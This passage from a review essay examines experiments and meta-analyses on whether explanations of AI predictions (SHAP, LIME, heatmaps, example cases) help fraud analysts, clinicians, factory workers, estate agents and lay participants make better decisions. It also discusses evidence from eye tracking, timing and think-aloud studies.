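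| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7 | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

(TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models made of decision trees.)

The score made analysts much faster and significantly more accurate. Regret barely changed, because they gained accuracy mainly by blocking fewer legitimate customers, and blocking a legitimate customer is the cheaper kind of mistake. None of the explanations improved on the score alone. Analysts took significantly longer with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, and real explanations did about as well as placebos. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, so it would have looked like the best option if only accuracy had been measured.

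None of the differences in regret was statistically significant, either with the original costs or with any alternatives the researchers tried. But each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught about 37 of them with the score and 28 to 30 with each of the real explanations. A drop that large would matter a great deal to the merchant, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it was real. The regret figures are also sensitive to a few large payments. If all payments had been the same size, LIME's error rates would have given a regret of about 9.7 instead of 11.6.

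### Confidence without better decisions

The analysts felt that the explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, which had the worst regret. They also rated the on-screen information higher when it included a real explanation.

Practice could have contributed to the rise in confidence, because the analysts went through the stages in a fixed order. But their confidence fell again with the placebos, which came last. They rated the information in those conditions as worse than the payment data alone, even though the same data and score were still on the screen. They had evidently looked at the placebos and noticed that something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

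Amarasinghe and colleagues conjecture that the analysts may have been learning to ignore explanations. They took 67 seconds per payment with TreeSHAP, the first explanation they saw, and 56 with random features at the end. Because the order was fixed, the difference could also come from greater familiarity with the task or from the explanations themselves.

The penalty for escalation weakens the conjecture further. The published times appear to include this penalty, which is ten minutes per escalated payment. Analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with TreeSHAP and 1.2% with random features, a difference of ten payments out of 500. That would add 12 seconds to the average time with TreeSHAP, enough to account for the whole gap. Analysts may have spent just as long looking at the screen with random features as with TreeSHAP.

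In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different habits. One said that explanations could point to data worth a further look, but considered them carefully only if they kept making sense. Another stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and found that this saved a lot of time. The third read the explanations and double-checked them. Averaging the three analysts' results could hide a benefit for one of them.

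Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They could spare only a few hours a week, so they had little time to get used to each type of explanation. They also received no feedback on their decisions. In their normal work, they periodically learn which cases they got wrong, and this might teach them when an explanation deserves attention.

### Clinicians' varied responses

Another small experiment shows how much an average can hide. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head, in three sessions of 65 images each. In the first session they saw only the image. In the second they also saw a model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks, and in the third an explanation was added.

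The explanation showed parts of older ultrasound images that the model had matched to parts of the new one, with heatmaps marking the areas that looked alike. It did not list feature contributions. The idea was that a clinician might reason the same way, by thinking that this fetus looks like a 30-week fetus she has seen before.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when clinicians saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, though the second drop could easily be due to chance. Between the last two sessions, six clinicians improved and four got worse. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days, for two clinicians, to an increase in error of 4.6 days for another.

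Much of this variation may reflect how closely each person followed the model, which was off by only 9.4 days on its own. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% with them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Relying more on a model that is more accurate than the clinician reduces error even if the explanations don't help the clinician tell the model's good estimates from its bad ones.

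Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI didn't predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more, which suggests they had some insight into their own performance. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with work on prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues (2023), who found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. The two findings may be compatible, because an explanation can influence a decision without improving it. We can't tell from either finding whether the clinicians looked closely at the explanations, which would take eye tracking.

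Nicolson and colleagues tested only ten clinicians. The clinicians always saw the explanations in the last session, so practice may account for some of the changes. The task was also only partly their own, because sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head and comparing it with a growth chart, and are not trained to do it by eye.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The clearest success comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had 48 workers there inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the board seemed to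 differ from a faultless one.

The comparison group saw the same score without the heatmap, so it was a true prediction-only condition. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of faultless boards that they approved.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
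| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

Factory workers with heatmaps followed correct advice more often than those without (98.6% of the time, up from 93.5%) and also overruled wrong advice more often (96.9%, up from 86.4%). They were no slower, at about five seconds per board. Explanations are supposed to improve both, but the experiments with lay participants seldom found that they did. The result for wrong advice is based on very few boards, since the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five of the 200.

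The radiology experiment produced different results. The team asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or the same score and a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to the AI's prediction. Radiologists with heatmaps did not find more lesions, but they raised fewer false alarms.

With heatmaps, the radiologists followed correct advice 82.1% of the time, up from 72.4%, but overruled wrong advice only 50.8% of the time, down from 57.7%. The heatmaps seem to have made them follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. This improved their accuracy overall because the AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays. On average, each radiologist gained about four correct answers where the AI was right and lost less than half of one where it was wrong.

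Whether this counts as human-AI synergy depends on the measure. Radiologists with heatmaps beat the AI on balanced accuracy, which gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much total weight as the 43 without. But their plain accuracy was about 79%, compared with about 90% for the AI. Factory workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on both measures.

Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap gives the expert no extra information from the AI's point of view, because the score is the same. But the heatmap also shows where the suspected defect is, which the score does not, and that is useful to a worker who has about ten seconds per board. A plain box drawn around the suspicious component might have helped as much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it helps to show people where to look, but weaker evidence that they benefit from understanding how the model works.

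### Deciding when to hand a case to the AI

Feature contributions might also help people judge their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which professionals decided, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. They chose without seeing the AI's prediction, so these were not model-in-the-loop decisions.

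In one experiment, 149 German estate agents each predicted the asking prices of four apartments. All first saw three example apartments with an AI's price predictions. A randomly chosen group also saw SHAP plots showing how each of eight features, such as living space, generally affected the predicted price. It also saw the SHAP contributions for the three examples. This group got no explanations for the four apartments they had to price.

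The agents were badly overconfident. Those without explanations expected to predict 54.2% of prices to within 10%, but managed 10.8%. Those who saw the plots expected 43.7% and managed 14.4%, which was not a significant improvement in skill. The agents who saw the plots delegated more often, in 54% of cases instead of 41%, and the average error of their final predictions was about €184,000 instead of €335,000.

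More delegation alone would have reduced the average error, because the AI was much more accurate than the agents. But if the extra delegated cases had been typical, the error would have fallen only to about €290,000. The rest of the improvement suggests that agents also got better at choosing which cases to keep, although some of it could be luck because the apartments varied between agents. When agents had to choose before seeing anything about the apartment, those who had seen the plots were no more accurate on the cases they kept than those who hadn't. This supports the idea that the plots had taught them something about when to trust themselves, not how to price apartments.

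The other experiment, in April 2025, had 200 finance and insurance workers predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Those who saw explanations delegated 59.1% of loans to the AI, compared with 53.5% without explanations, and the share of correct final predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Their confidence fell more on loans that people usually got wrong (6.5 percentage points) than on loans that people usually got right (3.6 points). The effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own.

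It is less clear what the participants learned from the plots. The estate agents who saw them didn't change how they weighed an apartment's features, or their beliefs about how the AI weighed those features. Better-calibrated confidence accounted for only about 23% of the increase in their delegation to the AI. Their average error, about €114,000, was still larger than it would have been if the AI had priced every apartment.

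### Why some explanations helped

The benefit of the heatmaps doesn't seem to have depended on expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with Mechanical Turk workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. People with no experience of circuit boards could compare the highlighted spot with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing.

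A more likely reason is that checking the highlighted spot often settled the question. A fraud analyst can confirm that an account is new, but many honest customers have new accounts, so she still has to decide whether this payment is fraudulent. Pictures alone don't solve this problem, since highlighting wrinkles did little to help the people guessing ages. One clinician in the ultrasound experiment complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". The fraud analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against other data, and for a record of how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments.

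The choice of cases probably matters too. The factory workers and radiologists worked with an AI that was usually right, and those without heatmaps often rejected its correct advice, so they had a lot to gain from following it more. The fraud analysts saw only payments the model was unsure about, so trusting it more would have helped them less.

The tasks with positive results were also studied in better experiments, which randomly assigned between 48 and 200 people to see an explanation or not. The fraud and ultrasound experiments had three and ten participants respectively, who all saw the conditions in the same order, and could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the larger studies tested heatmaps and general plots of a model's behaviour. Of these experiments, only the two with three analysts each gave professionals a list of feature contributions for the case they were deciding.

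## Pooled results across experiments

A study of three analysts is too small to show whether explanations help, and even an experiment with a few hundred people can miss a small benefit. A meta-analysis addresses this by converting the results of many experiments to a common scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Since 2022, three meta-analyses have compared people who saw a prediction and an explanation with people who saw only the prediction. All three found that explanations add little or nothing to accuracy on average.

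### Standardised differences and heterogeneity

Results from different experiments are usually put on a common scale using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their group's average). *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for Alufaisan and colleagues' income task. People who saw the model's predictions were right 70.0% of the time, and people who also saw an anchor were right 73.0% of the time. The standard deviation was about 10.6 points, so the standardised difference is 3.0 / 10.6 = 0.28.

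The scale allows easy and hard tasks to be combined, but it can make similar gains look very different. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points, a standardised difference of 0.50. In an experiment on choosing insulin doses, showing similar past situations raised accuracy by 8 points, but the standardised difference was 1.36 because participants' scores were much closer together. That comparison included only 23 people, so it has little weight in the average.

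The results of the 11 comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues pooled ranged from −0.55 to 1.36. Some of this variation is chance, since different participants would have produced different scores. The rest is heterogeneity, meaning that explanations really help more in some experiments than in others. The usual measure, I², estimates the share of the variation due to heterogeneity, which was 57% here.

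The average effect across the 11 comparisons was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. This interval describes only the average, and the experiments differed widely. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment of the same general kind would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. A company adding explanations to a new task could therefore expect anything from serious harm to a large benefit.

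Their estimate was early, and only six of their nine articles, with 999 observations in total, allowed this comparison. Nearly a third of those observations came from a comparison in which the "explanation" was only a statement of the model's confidence.

### What explanations add to a prediction

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) also pooled results, from 14 articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) extended the analysis to 27 articles. The tasks in the larger set include spotting fake hotel reviews, judging whether mushrooms are edible and predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

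| Meta-analysis | Articles | Prediction and explanation, compared with no help | Prediction and explanation, compared with prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The brackets give 95% intervals, and each article count combines both comparisons. The estimates in the three rows are close, but they aren't independent, because eight of the nine articles in the first analysis are also in the last. The newer experiments mainly made the estimate more precise. By 2026 the prediction-only comparison covered 7,706 participants, enough for an effect of 0.09 to be statistically significant.

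An effect of 0.09 is easier to grasp as a contest between two people. Pick one person at random from the group with explanations and one from the group without. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance that the first person scores higher is

Φ(d / √2)

where d is the standardised difference and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With no effect, the chance is 50%. With an effect of 0.09, it is 52.5%, and the ends of the interval correspond to 50.3% and 54.5%. For the effect of 0.52, which compares an explained prediction with no help at all, it is 64%. Most of that larger benefit evidently comes from the prediction.

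If scores have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, as they did in the income task, an effect size of 0.09 is slightly less than one extra correct decision per hundred. A merchant that reviews thousands of payments might welcome that gain if it had no drawbacks, but the fraud analysts who saw TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations took significantly longer over each payment.

People could also make a gain this small without understanding the explanations. Suppose a model is right on 80 cases out of 100, and explanations make people follow it two percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, or 0.12 standard deviations if the standard deviation of scores is ten points. A slight increase in trust could therefore account for the whole pooled effect. Haag pooled only overall accuracy, so the analysis can't show whether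 people got any better at telling good advice from bad.

The results varied somewhat less than in the 2022 analysis. Haag combined 68 comparisons, some of them from the same experiment. A standard measure of their total variation came to 133, and chance alone would have produced about 67, so about half of the variation was heterogeneity (I² = 50%). Dropping any single result left the average between 0.08 and 0.10. Dropping the five most unusual results left it at 0.10 and cut I² to 15%. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions caused most of the disagreement. That may be right, but removing the most extreme results from any collection tends to make the rest look more consistent.

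The average also leaves out many of the experiments most relevant to the fraud analyst. Haag included only experiments that put different people in each condition, because people who work through several conditions learn as they go. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes both experiments with the merchant's analysts and the one with ultrasound images. Haag also required answers that were either right or wrong, which excludes the experiments on guessing ages and pricing apartments. The Siemens factory experiment isn't among the 27 articles either. The pooled effect therefore mostly describes lay people doing short classification tasks.

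### Study quality

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, including how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they left out of the analysis, and whether they could have chosen which results to report. Of the 33 studies in the 27 articles, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk. Haag leniently counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

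| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation to a prediction |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The differences between the three groups were statistically significant. Haag also reports the middle estimate as significant on its own, but that is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. Without the four high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the evidence that explanations help at all on average depends partly on those studies.

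Poor methods could easily inflate the benefit. For example, researchers who exclude careless participants after the experiment may remove many of the people who ignored the explanation, which makes it look more useful. But four studies are very few, and they may have used tasks on which explanations really help more. The 2024 analysis found a similar pattern, with an effect of 0.38 in high-risk studies and 0.07 in low-risk ones, though it drew on some of the same experiments.

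Haag also checked for publication bias, which arises when researchers publish mainly their successes. Small published experiments then tend to show larger effects than big ones, because a small experiment needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Haag found no sign of this.

### Types of explanation and data

Some researchers hope that other kinds of explanation will work better than feature contributions. Haag compared feature contributions with examples, which show similar cases, and with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to differ for the model to predict something else. All the estimates below are relative to showing people only the prediction.

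| Type | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Examples | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

These results do not support the claim that other types of explanation work better on average than feature contributions. Feature contributions had the lowest estimate of the three types in the 2024 analysis and the highest in the analysis two years later, which included almost twice as many articles. The differences between types were not statistically significant in either analysis, so the change in order is probably noise.

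The 2026 column also doesn't show that feature contributions work best. Only their effect differs significantly from zero, but researchers have tested them far more often, which makes the estimate more precise. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals both include 0.11.

The categories are also broad. Haag's feature contributions include signed lists like the analyst's, but also highlighted words, saliency maps and charts of which features matter to a model overall. The counterfactuals include anchors, which are nearly the opposite because they describe what would keep the prediction the same. A design could work well for one task without affecting these averages much. Haag suspects that the fit between the task and the way the explanation presents its information matters more than the type of explanation.

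Schemmer and colleagues compared types of data. Giving people predictions with explanations improved on unaided work by 0.72 for text but only 0.01 for tabular data. The low tabular figure probably reflects the difficulty of predicting what defendants will do, because seven of the eight tabular comparisons asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth was the income task, where the effect was 0.78, slightly above the average for text. We can also learn little from the low figure about explanations themselves, because the comparison group had no predictions either.

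### Synergy with and without outcome feedback

In the invented fraud experiment, analysts got 78 payments right with the model and 70 without it. The model alone got 80 right, so the combination fell short of synergy. If the standard deviation of the scores is ten points, the improvement over the unaided analysts is 0.8 standard deviations and the synergy is −0.2.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. Synergy, which compares people with AI against the better of people alone or AI alone, was −0.23. In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues put the gain over people alone at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35. I² was above 92% for both of the newer figures, so results differed greatly between experiments.

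The 2024 analysis found that explanations didn't produce synergy. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (version dated May 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the explanations. They recorded how the experiments behind the same 370 results were set up. The typical participant made 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 articles included conditions with outcome feedback.

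They then estimated synergy with and without feedback, separately for experiments that showed explanations and experiments that didn't:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

With explanations but no feedback, the pair clearly did worse than the better of its two members. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that synergy occurred. The evidence that these two conditions differ is stronger. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a 97% probability that feedback goes with higher synergy when people have explanations. Among experiments without explanations, they found no good evidence that feedback made a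 difference.

Feedback might matter because an analyst who finds out which scores were wrong could notice that the model gives too much weight to an account being new. She could then discount that factor when it appears in an explanation. Without feedback, she can see that the model relies on the factor, but not whether it should.

However, none of the experiments assigned some people to receive feedback and others not. The comparison is between experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and models. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and Berger and colleagues list only five feedback articles that used explanations.

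Those five include the articles by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues. In both, people had explanations and feedback, but the explanations still didn't significantly improve on the prediction alone. Bansal and colleagues' participants and model were about equally accurate, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback, because people have less chance of making a much better model's decisions worse.

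Berger and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by repeating the analysis with each of the study characteristics from the 2024 paper in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but with so few articles, the check can't rule out that the results are due to a combination of differences between the studies, or to a difference nobody recorded. They call their results "by no means definitive", and showing that feedback causes the improvement would require experiments that assign it at random.

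The data could also understate the effect of feedback, because most of the experiments reported only average performance over the whole session, which mixes early decisions with those people made after learning something. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with results for each trial. In those studies, participants gradually relied more on the AI when it was better than they were, but only if they had informative signals to learn from.

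Participants in these experiments also got unusually good feedback. In 94 of the 98 results with feedback, they learned the right answer after every trial. The merchant's analysts hear about their mistakes only periodically, and when they block a payment, they may never find out whether the customer was honest.

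## Eye tracking, timing and think-aloud studies

When an explanation fails to improve a decision, people may not have looked at it, may have looked but not used it, or may have misread it. These problems need different remedies, since a more prominent display might help people who don't look at the explanation but wouldn't help those who misread it. To tell the problems apart, researchers have timed people, tracked their eyes, asked them to think aloud and tested how they interpreted the explanation.

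### Time spent on explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly read them. The study analysed the answers of 283 people from Prolific, who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw a table of facts such as grades and debts, gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and gave a final answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw feature contributions, shown as red and green highlighting on the table, as a bar chart, or as text.

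In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, judging by how soon they gave their final answer. In the second round of the experiment, one explanation contained a hidden attention check, an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one.

The hidden instruction came with the easiest case in the set, on which everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read on. They could also have glanced at the main contributions without reading every word. The result shows that most people didn't read the whole explanation, but not that they ignored it completely.

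Participants who answered quickly weren't careless about the task itself. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for answers that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people answer easy cases faster.

Disagreement with the AI was one of the best predictors of how long people took. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they spent only about half as long on the second step. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means people check least when they and the model have made the same mistake. Compared with seeing no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times with the bar chart and 4.0 times with the text, although much of the extra time with the text was spent reading the paragraph.

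When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds 42.9% of the time. The text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while highlighting made no clear difference. Spillner and colleagues overstate these effects by describing the change in odds as a change in how likely people were to switch. If 40% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to about 81%, roughly double. The estimate for the text is also very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 22.

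People who took longer over their first answer were less likely to switch from it. Time spent on the second step didn't significantly predict whether they switched.

The text didn't seem to help participants with no experience of AI tell good suggestions from bad ones. Those who read it switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience switched less often but somewhat more selectively, at 51.1% and 36.9%.

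The formats weren't all tested with the same AI. In the first round, which compared highlighting with no explanation, the researchers chose the suggestions in advance and then derived contributions to fit them. In the second, which tested the bar chart and the text, they used a real model and SHAP. Some of the difference between formats could therefore come from the change of system.

### Physicians' gaze in simulated intensive care

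In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used glasses fitted with cameras to record where 19 intensive care physicians looked, which timing can't show. The physicians worked in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw dose recommendations presented as an AI's and could revise their own doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, some safe and some dangerously high or low.

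Next to each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations at once. One listed the five inputs that mattered most. Another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying, a third compared the recommended dose with alternatives, and the last showed three past cases that had strongly influenced the AI's training.

Large objects attract more glances by chance, so Nagendran and colleagues compared the share of gaze that each object received with the share of the physician's view that it filled:

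| Where physicians looked | Gaze, as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|
| Vital signs monitor | 12.5 |
| Whole AI screen | 6.5 |
| Explanation: past cases | 6.1 |
| Explanation: risk of dying | 5.3 |
| Explanation: comparison of doses | 4.2 |
| Explanation: most important inputs | 3.3 |
| Paper chart | 1.6 |
| Patient mannequin | 1.3 |

The physicians looked at the explanations. The list of important inputs, the closest of the four to a feature-contribution explanation, got the least attention for its size, but still over three times as much as expected by chance.

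Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the increase almost entirely to the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones. The researchers did not consider this difference appreciable, but it is an increase of a quarter, and they concede that they had too few physicians to detect a difference reliably. It is therefore too early to conclude that physicians don't turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous.

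The researchers also found no strong correlation between the number of fixations and the AI's influence, measured by the weight of advice. This held for both drugs and for safe and unsafe recommendations. The physicians didn't look more at the explanations they found useful, either. Past cases attracted the most gaze for their size, but the physicians rated their usefulness at an average of only 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. The same team's earlier prescribing study had also cast doubt on usefulness ratings.

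People tend to blink less when they concentrate. The physicians blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, and 12.0 times while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. They may have concentrated less on the AI's output, although a paper chart and a large display might affect blinking in other ways.

### Why gaze does not prove use

A fixation shows where someone was looking, but not why. A physician may stare at an explanation because it is persuasive, because it makes no sense, or because she is looking for reasons to keep the dose she has already chosen. An experienced user may need only a glance to take in one familiar entry. Gaze data are better for ruling out use, since someone who never looks at an explanation can't be using what it contains.

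A stronger test is to change the content of the explanation and see whether decisions change with it. The studies that showed random features to fraud analysts and random maps to people guessing ages did this. In the intensive care simulation, every physician saw all four explanations with every recommendation, so their gaze can't show how any of the explanations affected the prescription.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 physicians in the simulation. Each treated six patients, two of whom received an unsafe recommendation. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the AI were about to carry them out automatically. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts requests for a senior colleague's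 opinion, so 83% is the fairer comparison with 29%.

Eye tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians, apparently the same 19 as in the 2024 paper, so the gaze results aren't independent confirmation. A useful added detail is that the physicians didn't look more at the monitor or the chart after seeing an unsafe recommendation. They had just chosen their own doses, so a recommendation far from those would have looked wrong immediately.

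The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme. In one scenario, the AI recommended a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, which a physician can reject without an explanation. An explanation would be more useful when a dose was only slightly wrong, or when the physician could check it quickly at the bedside, but the researchers tested neither case in this simulation.

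### How people decide to override a prediction

Asking people to talk while they work gives a more direct view of their reasons. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues did this with 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. They first judged 16 cases alone. Later they judged the same cases with an AI's prediction and an explanation, while saying what they were thinking.

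For half the cases, the explanation showed LIME's feature contributions, as bars for the income data and as coloured words for the biographies. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

People gave three kinds of reason for overriding the AI. Sometimes they already had a strong intuition about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Sometimes they had an intuition about a feature and thought the explanation gave it the wrong weight. Sometimes they noticed a sign of the AI's limits, such as a biography in an unusual format or a prediction that seemed to depend on gender. People often combined these reasons, and none of them guaranteed that the override was right.

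With example-based explanations, people could read the case first and form their own view. The coloured words that showed feature contributions in the biographies made this harder. One participant said the display led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. With feature contributions in general, people were more likely to say they had no strong opinion about the answer, and people without one tended to defer to the AI.

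The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. These were the participants' results:

| Accuracy | Alone | With feature contributions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The gap between feature contributions and examples was largest where the AI was wrong. Across both tasks, participants who saw feature contributions made 31 decisions in which the AI was wrong and they had originally been right. They kept the right answer in only 13 of them. With examples, participants kept it in 24 of 38 such decisions.

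In the transcripts, people with feature contributions abandoned a right answer in 18 decisions. In eight, they said they had only a weak intuition and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation convincing, although some had considered only part of it. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation and followed the AI anyway. These four are clear cases of people reading an explanation and not using it, which timing and eye tracking could not have identified.

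People also missed a useful warning in the feature contributions. When the positive and negative weights nearly cancel out, the prediction could easily have gone the other way. Chen and colleagues flagged the explanations with the most even balance, and their published counts imply that these made up 53% of the explanations people saw when the AI was wrong and 18% when it was right. Few participants mentioned the balance. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly about as rarely with a flagged explanation (22%) as with an unflagged one (19%).

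The examples contained a much more noticeable warning when the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, which in this experiment happened only when it was also wrong about the current one. People gave the right answer in 20 of 23 such decisions. When the AI had been right about both similar cases but was wrong about the current one, people were right in only 9 of 33.

Chen's participants saw only the predicted label. A risk score would have given them most of the information in the balance of the weights, because when SHAP's contributions nearly cancel out, the score is close to the baseline. The fraud analyst sees a score between 0 and 1, and can tell that the prediction is uncertain without studying a list of features.

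Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The comparison between explanations also isn't quite fair, because the examples included true answers, which gave participants new evidence about similar cases as well as an explanation of the model. The study had no prediction-only condition. Haag found no sign in the pooled results that examples generally work better than feature contributions. Participants who have to talk to a moderator may also pay more attention than they would at work, which makes it more striking that they missed the balance of the weights.

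### Overrated understanding

People who do read an explanation may learn less from it than they think. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the way people feel they understand something like a bicycle until they have to explain how it works. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people using SHAP.

Their participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with a predicted risk of default for each. Red cells had raised the prediction and blue cells had lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger contributions. Participants could load more requests or invent one and see what the model predicted. After exploring, they wrote down how the model worked, took an eight-question test on what it would predict, and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after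 each step:

| Average rating after | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations at first made the online group feel they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations.

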